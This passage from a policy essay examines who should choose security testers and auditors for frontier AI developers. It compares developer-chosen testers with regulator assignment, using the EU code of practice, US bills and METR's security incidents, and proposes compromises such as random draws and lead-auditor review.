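The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires independent external evaluation. Brundage and colleagues explain that this requirement applies only to the extent that a developer can find qualified assessors. The developer therefore looks for the assessors itself, and a shortage of them can excuse it from the requirement. Under DORA, by contrast, the authority can veto a bank's choice of testers. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

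California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk. This disclosure gives readers a reason to ask who the evaluators were, but it doesn't by itself change who chooses them.

Three major AI proposals were under discussion in the US Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would establish a new regulator within the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies. No private firm would do that work, so developers would have no firm to choose. The evaluators would depend on the government instead, and would have to be good enough to compete for jobs at the companies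 they inspect.

Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on another of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He doubts that it would have been better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden. The Next Web reported that the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. A licence does not make an evaluator independent, but a regulator can revoke it, just as CERT-In can remove an auditor from its panel in India.

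Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, voluntarily pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. Companies normally choose their partners, so the signatories will probably still select their own auditors or evaluators.

### The developers' case for choosing their own testers

The best argument for letting developers choose their testers is that attackers could reach a developer through any tester it uses. METR (2026) reported two security incidents at METR itself. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. If this can happen to an organisation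 with six levels of confidentiality, a developer has good reason to examine any tester closely before giving it access.

Trade secrets are another concern. There are so few specialists that a tester who works for one developer this month may work for its main competitor the next. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that sharing auditors can let information spread between companies. A government-appointed tester might also pass what it learned to the government, which could worry a developer's customers in other countries.

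An official might also assign a tester with the wrong skills, and the developer would bear the cost if that tester interrupted a training run.

Finally, developers can say that they don't need to be forced, because a theft of the weights would hurt them too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, treats outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when they are appropriate.

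This last argument is good but incomplete, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. A developer may therefore want less testing than the public would, and may prefer not to hear shortly before a launch that repairs will take six months.

### The case for assignment, and a compromise

Outsiders have more reason to want testers assigned, rather than chosen by the client, when the client is an AI developer than in most penetration testing. They have few similar reports to compare, and a tester with so few possible clients has more to lose by displeasing one.

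Most of the developers' objections concern who gets access, and safeguards can address many of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the company. METR already uses Anthropic's equipment and offices under an agreement between the two. The same precautions would work if a regulator, rather than Anthropic, chose the auditors.

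A developer should also be able to reject a tester, but only if it gives a good reason, such as the tester's recent work for a competitor or a failed security check. If two of six qualified firms are lenient, a developer that wants a lenient one and can choose freely will get one every time. If a regulator draws a name at random, the chance of getting a lenient firm is 33%. That chance rises to 60% if the developer may reject the first name without explanation, and to 80% if it may reject two. The Italian draw avoids this problem by allowing no such rejections. But even justified objections could use up a list of six quickly, so assignment would work badly until more firms qualified.

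A cheaper compromise would let the developer keep its own tester but have someone else read the reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a developer hires penetration testers separately, the lead auditor should have access to their findings and check that nothing is missed by both the ordinary security tests and those specific to AI. If this auditor also received the drafts, it could compare them with the final reports, as regulators can under CBEST. No additional firm would need to attack the developer's systems, and the auditor could read the documents on the developer's premises.

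This would still let the developer choose the scope. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor did not examine and why, and want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If a developer excluded the servers that store its model weights from a test, its customers would then see that in the same report as the result. The arrangement also works only if the lead auditor is more independent than the tester. An auditor that the developer chose and paid would have the same reasons to overlook a lowered rating as the tester had to lower it, so funding lead auditors through a levy or selecting them by random draw would do more good than doing the same for penetration testers.
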